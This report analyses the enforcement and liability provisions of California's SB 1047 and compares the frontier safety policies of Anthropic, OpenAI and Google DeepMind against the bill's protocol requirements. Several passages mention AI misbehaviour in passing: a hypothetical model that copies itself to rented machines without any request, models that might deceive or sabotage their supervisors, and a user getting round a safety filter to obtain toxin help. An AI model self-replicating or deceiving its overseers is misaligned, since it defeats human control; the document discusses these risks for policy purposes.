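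People disagreed about how much the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions mattered. Calvin said that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and called the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". Anthropic, in its August letter to Newsom, worried that the Attorney General could still use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before any harm had occurred. Both descriptions are fair, because the Attorney General could have sued over almost any violation, but a judge would have had little reason to issue an order about a missed test that the company had since run. In a serious case, the threatened injury would have been mass death, which is plainly irreparable, so the argument would have been about how likely the violation was to lead to it.

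Earlier versions of the bill named full shutdown and deletion of a model as possible remedies. Anthropic objected in July that deletion could destroy an asset that took enormous time and money to create, and proposed that the developer instead keep a few copies of the weights under strict security. The August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion. The Attorney General could still have asked for either, because the final list of remedies includes any other relief the court considers appropriate.

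### What the example developer could have owed

For a first violation, the bill capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For any later violation, the cap was 30%. The example developer's computing power cost $150 million, so a court could have awarded up to $15 million for a first violation and up to $45 million for a later one.

The bill does not specify how to count violations. Suppose a company breaks four rules in its protocol in one week, and each breach injures someone. The company would argue that this was a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $15 million. The Attorney General might count four, which would allow $15 million for the first and $45 million for each of the other three, or $150 million in all.

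The penalty for a single violation could have been small compared with the profit from it. If skipping a month of tests let a company release its model a month early and earn an extra $30 million, a $15 million penalty would still have left it $15 million ahead. The cap on penalties also did not take into account salaries, data or revenue, so it would have stayed the same however successful the model became.

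The penalties would have applied from 1 January 2026, but the bill's wording leaves it unclear whether the violation had to occur after that date or only the harm or threat. If a developer had skipped a test in October 2025 and someone had been hurt in February 2026, the developer would have argued that its violation came too early. The Attorney General could have replied that offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk was itself a violation, and that the developer was still doing so in February.

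The Attorney General could also have sought:

- a declaration by the court that the company had broken the law;
- monetary damages, although the bill does not specify whose losses they would cover;
- punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice;
- attorney's fees and costs.

Penalties would have gone to a state fund for law enforcement, not to victims. The bill gave victims no new right to sue but left their existing rights alone. Those rights come mainly from tort law, under which injured people sue whoever harmed them. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Someone injured by the example developer's model could therefore have used a breach of SB 1047 as evidence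 of negligence in a private suit.

Two provisions would have made liability harder to avoid. The first voided clauses in a developer's terms of service that shifted its liability to customers. The second limited a developer's ability to protect itself by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with no money. A court would have had to hold affiliated companies liable together, as far as the law allowed, if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery.

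### The four factors

Much of section 22603 turns on whether the developer took reasonable care. To decide this, a court would have had to consider:

1. the quality of the developer's protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. whether the protocol, and the way the developer carried it out, was worse than, similar to or better than what other companies with equally powerful models had done;
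4. the quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

The bill calls these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". A court would have had to consider all of them, but none would have decided the case. The bill does not specify how to weigh them. A company with the best protocol in the industry could have followed every line and still lost, for example because it dismissed a credible warning about a danger that the protocol did not mention. The bill thus offered no safe harbour, which is a guarantee that a company will escape liability if it does certain things. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of safe harbours because such guarantees reduce a company's reason to do more than the rules require.

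The factors concerned only the duties that depended on reasonable care. The duty to implement the protocol as written was stricter, so breaking a rule in the protocol could have been both a violation in itself and evidence that the company had been careless more generally.

The factor on risk management addressed a known problem with negligence law. If a company studies a danger and records what it finds, an injured person can later use the record to show that the company knew. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues warned that fear of liability could discourage developers from investigating their models, and suggested that legislatures might treat investigation and documentation as evidence of care. The August amendments did roughly this. If 9 of the example developer's volunteers finished the biology task with the model and only 2 without it, a plaintiff could still use the result to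 prove the company knew of the danger. But the company could use the same study to show it had looked for dangers. The study would have helped much less if the company had then done nothing, because the factor covered managing risks as well as finding them.

### A good protocol ignored and a weak one followed

In March 2026, the example developer loosens its filter because customers complain that it blocks ordinary chemistry homework. Its protocol requires it to repeat the biology tests after any change to the filter and to let skilled testers attack the new version for a week. The company skips both steps to meet a deadline for a large customer. In May, someone gets round the new filter with a simple trick and uses the model to help make a toxin that kills 40 people.

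The protocol is good, and better than most competitors', but the company failed to follow it when it mattered most and handled the risk poorly from March onwards. A court would probably find that the company did not take reasonable care. The protocol would be among the Attorney General's best evidence, because the company wrote down what a careful developer should do and then didn't do it. The company's strongest defence would be that skipping the tests did not cause the deaths, because the testers would have missed the trick too, but that is hard to argue when the trick was simple.

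Suppose a rival has a much weaker protocol. A single contractor sends the finished product 50 written questions about dangerous chemistry, and the rival may release it if fewer than 5 of the answers are useful. The contractor finds 3 useful answers. The rival releases the product, as the protocol allows, and someone uses it to kill 40 people in the same way.

The rival has followed its protocol perfectly, but this would help it very little, because a test without determined attackers gives almost no evidence of what a determined attacker can do, and other developers had done better. The Attorney General could also argue that the protocol had violated item (A) from the start, because it never specified protections that amounted to reasonable care. The rival might still fare better than the example developer on punitive damages. The example developer deliberately skipped a precaution it knew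 about, which a court could treat as conscious disregard for people's safety, while the rival may honestly have believed its test was good enough.

Each demanding rule a company added would have improved its protocol but also given the company one more rule to break. A company would have had good reason to write a strong protocol if it trusted its staff to follow it, but one that expected not to follow every rule might have preferred a modest protocol, even though that would have counted against it.

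### False statements and employees' reports

Section 22607 prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the protocol, but only if they were made "in a manner that violates" other state law, in particular the part of the Business and Professions Code that contains California's unfair competition law, which bans fraudulent business practices. If the example developer's website claimed that outside experts attacked the filter every month, when nobody had done so since January, the claim would probably have violated both the unfair competition law and Section 22607. An executive's false remark at a private dinner might not have violated either law.

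Anthropic counted honesty among the bill's main benefits. In its August letter, it argued that nothing prevented companies from misleading people about their protocols or the results of tests run under them. This overstates what the bill's clause on misleading statements would have changed, since the clause covered only statements that state law already prohibited. In July, the company had proposed enforcement against materially false statements about a protocol, whether or not state law already prohibited them. The bill's requirement that companies publish their protocols would have done more for honesty, because a published rule is a definite claim that someone can check.

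Employees could often have checked most easily whether a developer was following its protocol. A developer could not have stopped them, through their contracts or otherwise, from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a suspected violation of section 22603 or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The employee would have needed only reasonable cause for the belief. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, as well as corporate officers, so the officer who signed the yearly statement of compliance would also have been protected.

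Suppose that in July 2026 a security engineer at the example developer notices that, since April, nobody has reviewed the list of people who can copy the weights, although the protocol requires a monthly review. She can report the rule and the missing records without having to show that the lapse is dangerous, and the Attorney General can then ask for the full protocol. If the company punishes her, she can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues.

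The bill's two grounds for reporting to the state do not mention false statements, so an engineer whose company followed its protocol but lied about it to the public would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the bill left in place. That law would usually have been enough, because the bill prohibited such a lie only if it already violated state law.

Anthropic wanted to limit the bill's whistleblower protections to reports of false statements and failures to follow the protocol. That version would not have protected an engineer who reported that the protocol itself was dangerously weak. The enrolled text would have, because a weak protocol could violate item (A).

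### Liability after a catastrophe

Combining late penalties with early injunctions was a compromise in a dispute about when the state should step in. On one side, Anthropic argued in its July letter that AI safety was too young a field for the state to know which precautions worked, so companies should decide what their protocols contained. It said a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if a protocol that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model.

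Anthropic's letter compares a model with a laptop. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, a court will not hold the manufacturer responsible, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. A developer can in principle train a model not to help, so Anthropic thought it should have a duty to investigate such uses and take reasonable measures against them. The company added that this approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, at their own peril.

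Other people would have faced most of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a related problem. If each company decides for itself how safe its models are, the companies most eager to release them may be those that have most underestimated the risk, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A rule that applies before release can bind those companies whatever they believe about the risk.

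A company also cannot pay in full for a harm larger than its assets. Ramakrishnan illustrated this problem in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, two years after his article with van der Merwe. His example is a company that has $5 billion in assets, might cause $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three safety programmes. The costs and probabilities below are his, and the expected losses follow from them.

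| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | Expected loss to the company if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

When all the damage is counted, the comprehensive programme has by far the lowest total expected cost, at $400 million against about $2 billion for the basic one. But the company can lose no more than the $5 billion it has. Under strict liability, where it must pay however careful it was, the basic programme costs it $60 million in total, the advanced one $75 million and the comprehensive one $205 million, so it chooses the basic one.

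Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives better incentives in this situation, because a company that takes enough care may owe nothing. This is partly true. If courts would excuse a company with the advanced programme but not one with the basic programme, the advanced one costs only $50 million in total and becomes the better choice. But on these figures, no verdict could make the comprehensive programme worthwhile for the company. If courts excused only companies with that programme, the company would do best to return to the basic one and risk liability. SB 1047's penalties would barely have changed this calculation, since a 1% chance of paying $15 million has an expected cost of $150,000.

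An injunction avoids this problem because it can require a precaution before there is any damage to pay for. The other main objection to relying on courts still applies: judges and juries may not know enough to tell a good protocol from a bad one. Expert witnesses can help, but Ramakrishnan points out that many of the people best able to testify have friends at the leading companies and probably own shares in them, while independent testing groups depend on those companies for access to models. A judge asked for an injunction would have needed the same experts, and would have had to predict harm rather than assess harm that had already happened, as a court awarding damages could.

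When Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division from the bill, he removed a regulator that might have overreached, but he also removed the officials most likely to notice a weak protocol in time for the state to seek an injunction.

Anthropic judged the amended bill halfway between its proposal and the original. Wiener had limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat and made the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care, both largely as the company had asked. But he kept the nine content requirements and let the Attorney General enforce them by injunction before anyone was hurt. He also kept the yearly audits and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

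In its August letter, the company also acknowledged that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives, such as liability or regulation of insurance, and thought prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three years. Ramakrishnan's view has since moved further in that direction. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that such capabilities were emerging, and called for independent parties with the legal power to check developers before harm occurs.

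### Whether comparison with peers would have raised standards

Suppose five companies have comparably powerful models. Four of them test for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed, and the fifth tests only its finished product. If the fifth company's model contributes to a disaster, the Attorney General can point to four competitors that did more. The company's lawyers would anticipate this argument. As Ramakrishnan notes, negligence law lets a general counsel tell the company's leaders that matching or exceeding best practice gives some protection against ruin.

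But suppose none of the five tests its model this way. Their protocols would then be comparable, and the first company to add the test would have to pay for it and perhaps delay its release, in return for an advantage in a lawsuit that may never happen. thezvi raises the same worry, asking what happens if the widely accepted standard is far too low. Standards could also fall. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under competitive pressure, one company's irresponsible practices can weaken the others' reasons to be careful.

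The bill partly addressed this by also requiring a court to consider the quality of the protocol itself. Negligence law has long allowed a court to find a whole industry careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugboat owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held that an entire trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

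One tugboat line had supplied radios, however, which made it easier to show that they were available and practical. If no AI developer had tried a particular safeguard, the Attorney General would have had to prove that it existed and would have worked, with help from experts who might well have ties to the industry. The comparison would therefore probably have brought careless companies up to the usual level without raising that level much. It would have raised it more if at least one company had gone further than the others and published enough detail for them to copy. It would have had the least effect on a company whose model was far ahead of everyone else's, since that company had no real peers.

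Redaction would have made it harder for victims to compare the companies' protocols, because they could have seen only the public copies. The Attorney General could have asked all five companies for their full protocols, though the bill does not specify whether the state could use one company's secrets in court against another.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures might consider a stricter comparison. A developer at fault for a catastrophe would owe extra damages or penalties if it lacked a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. In that case, its officers and directors could also be personally liable. In the example, once one company tested its models without safeguards, the other four would have had a strong reason to do the same. Under SB 1047, they could more safely have waited until the practice was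 common.

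## How the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare in content

A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have compared its protocol with those of its peers. In August 2024, the closest existing documents were the voluntary policies on catastrophic risk that some AI companies had published. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

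### Wiener's claim and OpenAI's opposition

When OpenAI opposed the bill, Wiener pointed to the companies' earlier promises. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* quotes him as saying that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", meaning test their large models for catastrophic risk. A month earlier, Anthropic had called the protocols in the July draft "broadly similar in spirit" to its own policy and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a smaller AI company. It added that 16 companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish such policies. Anthropic had already applied its policy to two major product launches and considered the burden reasonable for any company with the resources to train a covered model.

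OpenAI did not dispute the resemblance. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them. It wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. It also feared that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It mentioned the protocols only as an example of a national security matter that the bill would put under state officials.

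According to PYMNTS, Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". This was nearly right about OpenAI's letter, which objected to the officials who would enforce the protocol duty but did not call any of the nine required contents unreasonable. Wiener said he too would prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. He added that leaving California would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business there.

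All three companies had published plans to test their models for catastrophic risks, which confirms the part of Wiener's claim about testing. But only three of the bill's nine items concern testing.

### The three policies in August 2024

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. The models it sold in August 2024 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and it could not release the model if expert testers found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. GovAI's *Anthropic’s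 RSP v3.0* notes that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic was to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a company can quadruple it without using four times as many operations. A model might cross a danger threshold between two tests, so Anthropic meant to design its tests to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the threshold.

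Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and ability to act autonomously. They rated it both without and with safeguards, and each time its overall rating was the worst it received in any area. OpenAI could release a model only if its overall rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. A model would have rated high if it gave someone with basic training in biology meaningfully better help in creating a biological threat. OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled.

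Google DeepMind's framework was the newest and least settled. It set capability thresholds, which the company called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It described several grades of security and deployment safeguards but had not decided which grade each capability required. When a test gave a warning, staff would draw up a response plan. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development or release, or run more precise tests to confirm that the model had not reached the threshold. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) set a goal of having the framework working by early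 2025, about when the example developer would have needed its protocol.

The different multiples lead to different testing schedules. Suppose the example developer's previous model used 10^25 operations, its new one uses just over 10^26, and its algorithms have not improved. Under OpenAI's rule, it would test the new model about 20%, 40% and 80% of the way through training. Under Anthropic's, it would test once, at about 40%, and under Google DeepMind's, once at about 60%. Anthropic's three-month rule would add tests in June and September, because this run lasts about eight months. The bill set no interval, so the developer could have put any of these schedules in its protocol, subject to reasonable care.

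### The newest versions

All three companies have since rewritten their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer contains the general promise to pause. It has four capability thresholds:

- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
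- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
- having enough access and autonomy in important institutions to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as AI, robotics and weapons development.

At the first threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, vetting of users exempt from them, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. The industry-wide recommendation is that a developer be able to argue strongly that neither use nor theft of its model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its models' abilities, their safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify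 the remaining risk.

The research threshold is unusual because it can depend on the pace of progress instead of a test of one model. Anthropic considers it reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers it reached if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is expected to, and automated research is a plausible cause. The policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. At double that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it normally would in two.

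Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. A model with high capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, while one with critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI documents a model's capabilities in one report and its safeguards in another before deciding whether to release it.

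OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked areas because it concluded that persuasion did not fit the new definition of severe harm. thezvi found this reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached the critical level if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest, and it is hard to see why that would be harmless. SB 1047 would not have filled this gap, because the bill covers persuasion only if it leads to a critical harm.

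Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The company still sets critical capability levels, checks models for them throughout their life, and prepares safeguards in advance. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation to the misuse risks. Version 3.1 added another set of capability levels and a stricter security standard, and combined the risks from misaligned models with those from automated AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the update an improvement but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

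### The policies beside the nine items

The table compares each policy's content with the bill's nine items. "Met" means the policy has a definite rule or method for the item's subject, "partly" means it addresses the subject but leaves out something important, and "absent" means it does not address what the item required. The last row concerns when the bill required the protocol.

| Required content | Anthropic 2023 | Anthropic 2026 | OpenAI 2023 | OpenAI 2025 | Google DeepMind 2024 | Google DeepMind 2026 |
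|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Protections that amount to reasonable care | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| (B) Requirements that an outsider can check | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| (C) A testing procedure | Met | Partly | Met | Met | Partly | Partly |
| (D) How the tests cover later modifications | Met | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
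| (E) How the tests cover models that modify or create models | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| (F) How the developer will fulfil every duty in the new law | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| (G) How the developer will implement safeguards | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| (H) Conditions for a full shutdown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
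| (I) A procedure for changing the document | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly |
| In force before training, for a particular model | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

These are judgements, and the row for item (A) is the least certain, because only a court could have decided whether a policy's protections amounted to reasonable care. Each 2024 policy had an obvious gap. Anthropic had not yet worked out the safeguards for ASL-4, OpenAI had mostly not specified which safeguards would bring a high rating down to medium, and Google DeepMind had not matched its safeguards to its thresholds.

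The policies only partly cover item (E) because they focus on models that speed up AI research. They give much less attention to the danger that someone will use one model to remove another's safeguards, which takes fewer resources.

The early policies could not have satisfied item (F), which requires a company to describe how it would obey the law, because nobody had proposed SB 1047 in 2023. The newer policies deliberately omit legal duties. Anthropic covers them in separate documents, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for them in May 2026.

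Anthropic's phrase "similar in spirit" was therefore fair. Wiener's version is accurate about testing, but a company that had only retitled its existing policy in February 2025 would not have had a valid protocol.

### Full shutdown

All three policies set conditions for stopping an activity, usually a training run or a planned release, but none set conditions for switching off a model already in use, along with every copy the company controlled.

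Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest. If the company found that a model on the market was more dangerous than its tests had shown, it would stop selling to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to withdraw a model, because the sixfold buffer should give enough warning.

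Suppose in July 2026 the example developer finds that its model, on the market for eight months, has begun copying itself to rented machines. Turning away new customers would not affect the copies. A filter might not help either, because it screens customers' requests, and the model is acting without a request. Item (H) required the developer to decide in advance when it would turn everything off, even though its earlier precautions were supposed to prevent this.

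The newest versions still have this gap. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has built or is about to build a model that reaches the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. These provisions could keep a dangerous model off the market, but they don't specify when Anthropic would shut down a model that customers already depend on.

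A shutdown plan would have been one of the easier additions for the companies to make under the bill. They already had engineers who could take a model offline, and writing down the conditions for doing so would have required a few difficult meetings but little new research.

### Later modifications and derivatives

The 2023 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI were more specific about later modifications than their newest policies are. Anthropic treated a model as ASL-3 if post-training work costing less than 1% of the original training could give it the dangerous abilities. For the example developer, that limit is $1.5 million. Under the bill, a fine-tuned copy could remain a derivative until the fine-tuning cost about $45 million, 30 times as much. Anthropic's figure was a reasonable guess at what most attackers could afford, but a protocol would also have had to address richer attackers.

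In 2023, OpenAI planned to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse and stripped of safeguards. This is close to what item (D) required, though OpenAI did not say how much effort should go into the fine-tuning. Its 2025 framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and has the best available software tools. Such tests would show what a customer could do after getting past the model's refusals, but not necessarily what a specialist could do after training the model for months more.

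Google DeepMind's three-month rule in 2024 depended on progress in fine-tuning, so better methods could prompt a new test even if the model had not changed. The company did not describe the modifications the test would include.

Anthropic now asks developers to consider attackers who steal and modify a model's weights, but does not specify a test for this. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic made essentially the same complaint about the July draft of SB 1047 and has since applied that reasoning to its own policy.

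The three policies fall further short of the bill on derivatives made by other people. They mainly cover models that the company itself trains and releases, while the bill made the developer responsible for risks from versions that outsiders might create. The gap is small for a company that keeps its weights private, because customers' fine-tuned versions run on its servers, where it can monitor them. It is much larger for a company that publishes weights, as Google does with its Gemma models. Google DeepMind recognised in 2024 that releasing weights could let people remove a model's safeguards, but its framework had no procedure for assessing versions that outsiders made after a model's release.

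### Wording that an outsider could check

Anthropic's experience shows why item (B) mattered. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that it had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model in some tests. Anyone with the test dates could have found the missed deadline, and the company could hardly have explained it away.

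The sixfold buffer was harder to check, even though it was an exact number. In one area, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer. Its methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from a danger line, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. An auditor enforcing the buffer would have needed a measurement that nobody knew how to make. To meet item (B), a protocol would have needed a simpler substitute, such as a fixed score on a named test.

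Many of the checkable rules in Anthropic's 2026 policy concern documentation. An outsider could verify that a Risk Report appeared within six months of the previous one, or that at least 200 employees received the unredacted version. The policy's central standard is that a developer should make "a strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had published an argument but might not be able to judge whether it was strong enough.

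OpenAI's 2023 rule against releasing a model rated above medium is clear, but OpenAI's own staff decided the rating. Its 2025 framework has a similar weakness. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, but says the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The post concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair criticism of the rules on how good safeguards must be, but too harsh on the rules about when they are necessary, which do commit the company to something.

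A more precise rule might bar release until 10 skilled testers had each spent five days attacking the filter and none had obtained usable instructions for any weapon on a list that specialists drew up beforehand. The numbers could be wrong, but an outsider could tell whether the company had followed the rule. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had the least precise wording, because the company only "aimed" to test at its chosen intervals, so it could miss one without breaking a promise.

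### A duty tied to one model

The companies' policies each apply to many models, whereas the bill's protocol requirement would have applied separately to each covered model. A company could have reused an old protocol, but before training each new model, it would have had to check that its protections were adequate.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess a model before using it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Many requirements in the newest policies apply later. OpenAI's 2025 framework mainly covers models that the company plans to release and powerful systems that it uses internally. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the models in public use on a given date and some internal ones. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly,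 it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use throughout that time.

Anthropic's research threshold can apply even when no existing model has reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

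As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. But they leave it unclear which of the policy's duties now apply. For example, Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information from the public version. A model is highly capable if the company concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. So Anthropic could have crossed the threshold as a company without yet having a model that triggers the review. This question would not have arisen under the bill, because each of its duties depended on a covered model that someone was training, using or releasing.

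Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that later that month, as a precaution, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January after raising the safety and security standards it required before training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement differently, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

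The delay that Mathur describes was meant to give Anthropic time to strengthen its protections for a model before training it, which is close to the intended effect of the bill's timing. But Anthropic set both the standard and the date itself. Mathur also reports that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to assess risks to alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model.

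### Capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them

The policies went furthest beyond the bill in naming dangerous abilities and setting out in advance how the company would respond to them. SB 1047 listed harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, but it left the developer to decide how capable a model had to be before the risk became unreasonable.

Suppose that in September 2025 the example developer finds that its model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. Under OpenAI's 2023 policy, the model's risk before safeguards would have been rated high. The developer would have had to tighten security and could not have released the model until safeguards lowered the rating to medium. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the model would have reached ASL-3, and the security and release rules for that level would have applied. Under SB 1047, the developer would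 have had to take reasonable care and avoid an unreasonable risk. It might have taken the same precautions, but only after an argument about what those terms required, at a time when it was eager to sell the model.

The thresholds could still have mattered under the bill, because a developer's precautions would have been compared with those of its peers. A developer that released such a model without the special protection its competitors' policies called for would have had trouble showing that it had been careful. If those competitors had since weakened or removed the threshold, the developer could have cited that in its defence.

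The policies also cover some dangers at an earlier stage than the bill did. All three companies treat a model's ability to greatly speed up AI research as a reason for stronger protection, even though speeding up research is not itself a critical harm and a later disaster might be impossible to trace back to the model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also address models that might deceive or sabotage the people supervising them. Under the bill, sabotage would have mattered only if it created a risk of critical harm.

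In other respects the bill was broader. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack on a power grid that caused $2 billion of damage and killed nobody would fall far below that threshold, but it would have exceeded the bill's $500 million threshold for a critical harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covers those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

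Cyberattacks are also missing from Anthropic's four thresholds. These are a minimum, so the company can add other dangers to its Risk Reports, but it has not committed to particular safeguards for a model that can attack critical infrastructure. If the example developer had used this policy as its protocol, it would have had to write the provisions on cyberattacks itself.

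## Who can change the companies' policies and who checks them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each change their policies without any outsider's permission. Anthropic, for example, could add cyberattacks to its thresholds or remove biological weapons. SB 1047 would also have let a developer rewrite its protocol, but the developer would have had to follow a procedure it had described beforehand, publish any material change within 30 days, and make sure the new version still described reasonable care.

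### Approval, oversight and audits

Anthropic has the most detailed rules of the three. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log the differences, and it keeps old versions on its website. On publication, the voluntary policy is stricter than the bill, which would have allowed a month's delay and did not require old versions to stay online.

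About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that a Risk Report came out on time but does not judge whether its argument was sound. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to judge both. A separate external review does examine a Risk Report's reasoning, and its rules on reviewers' conflicts of interest are more specific than anything in the bill. Anthropic must commission this review for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. For other reports, it must do so only when the Trust asks, a power the Trust has had since April 2026.

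OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025). Changes to the framework go through the same process. OpenAI's nonprofit parent also has a Safety and Security Committee. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), this committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release.

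Google DeepMind relies on internal councils to review how it applies its framework, with little outside accountability.

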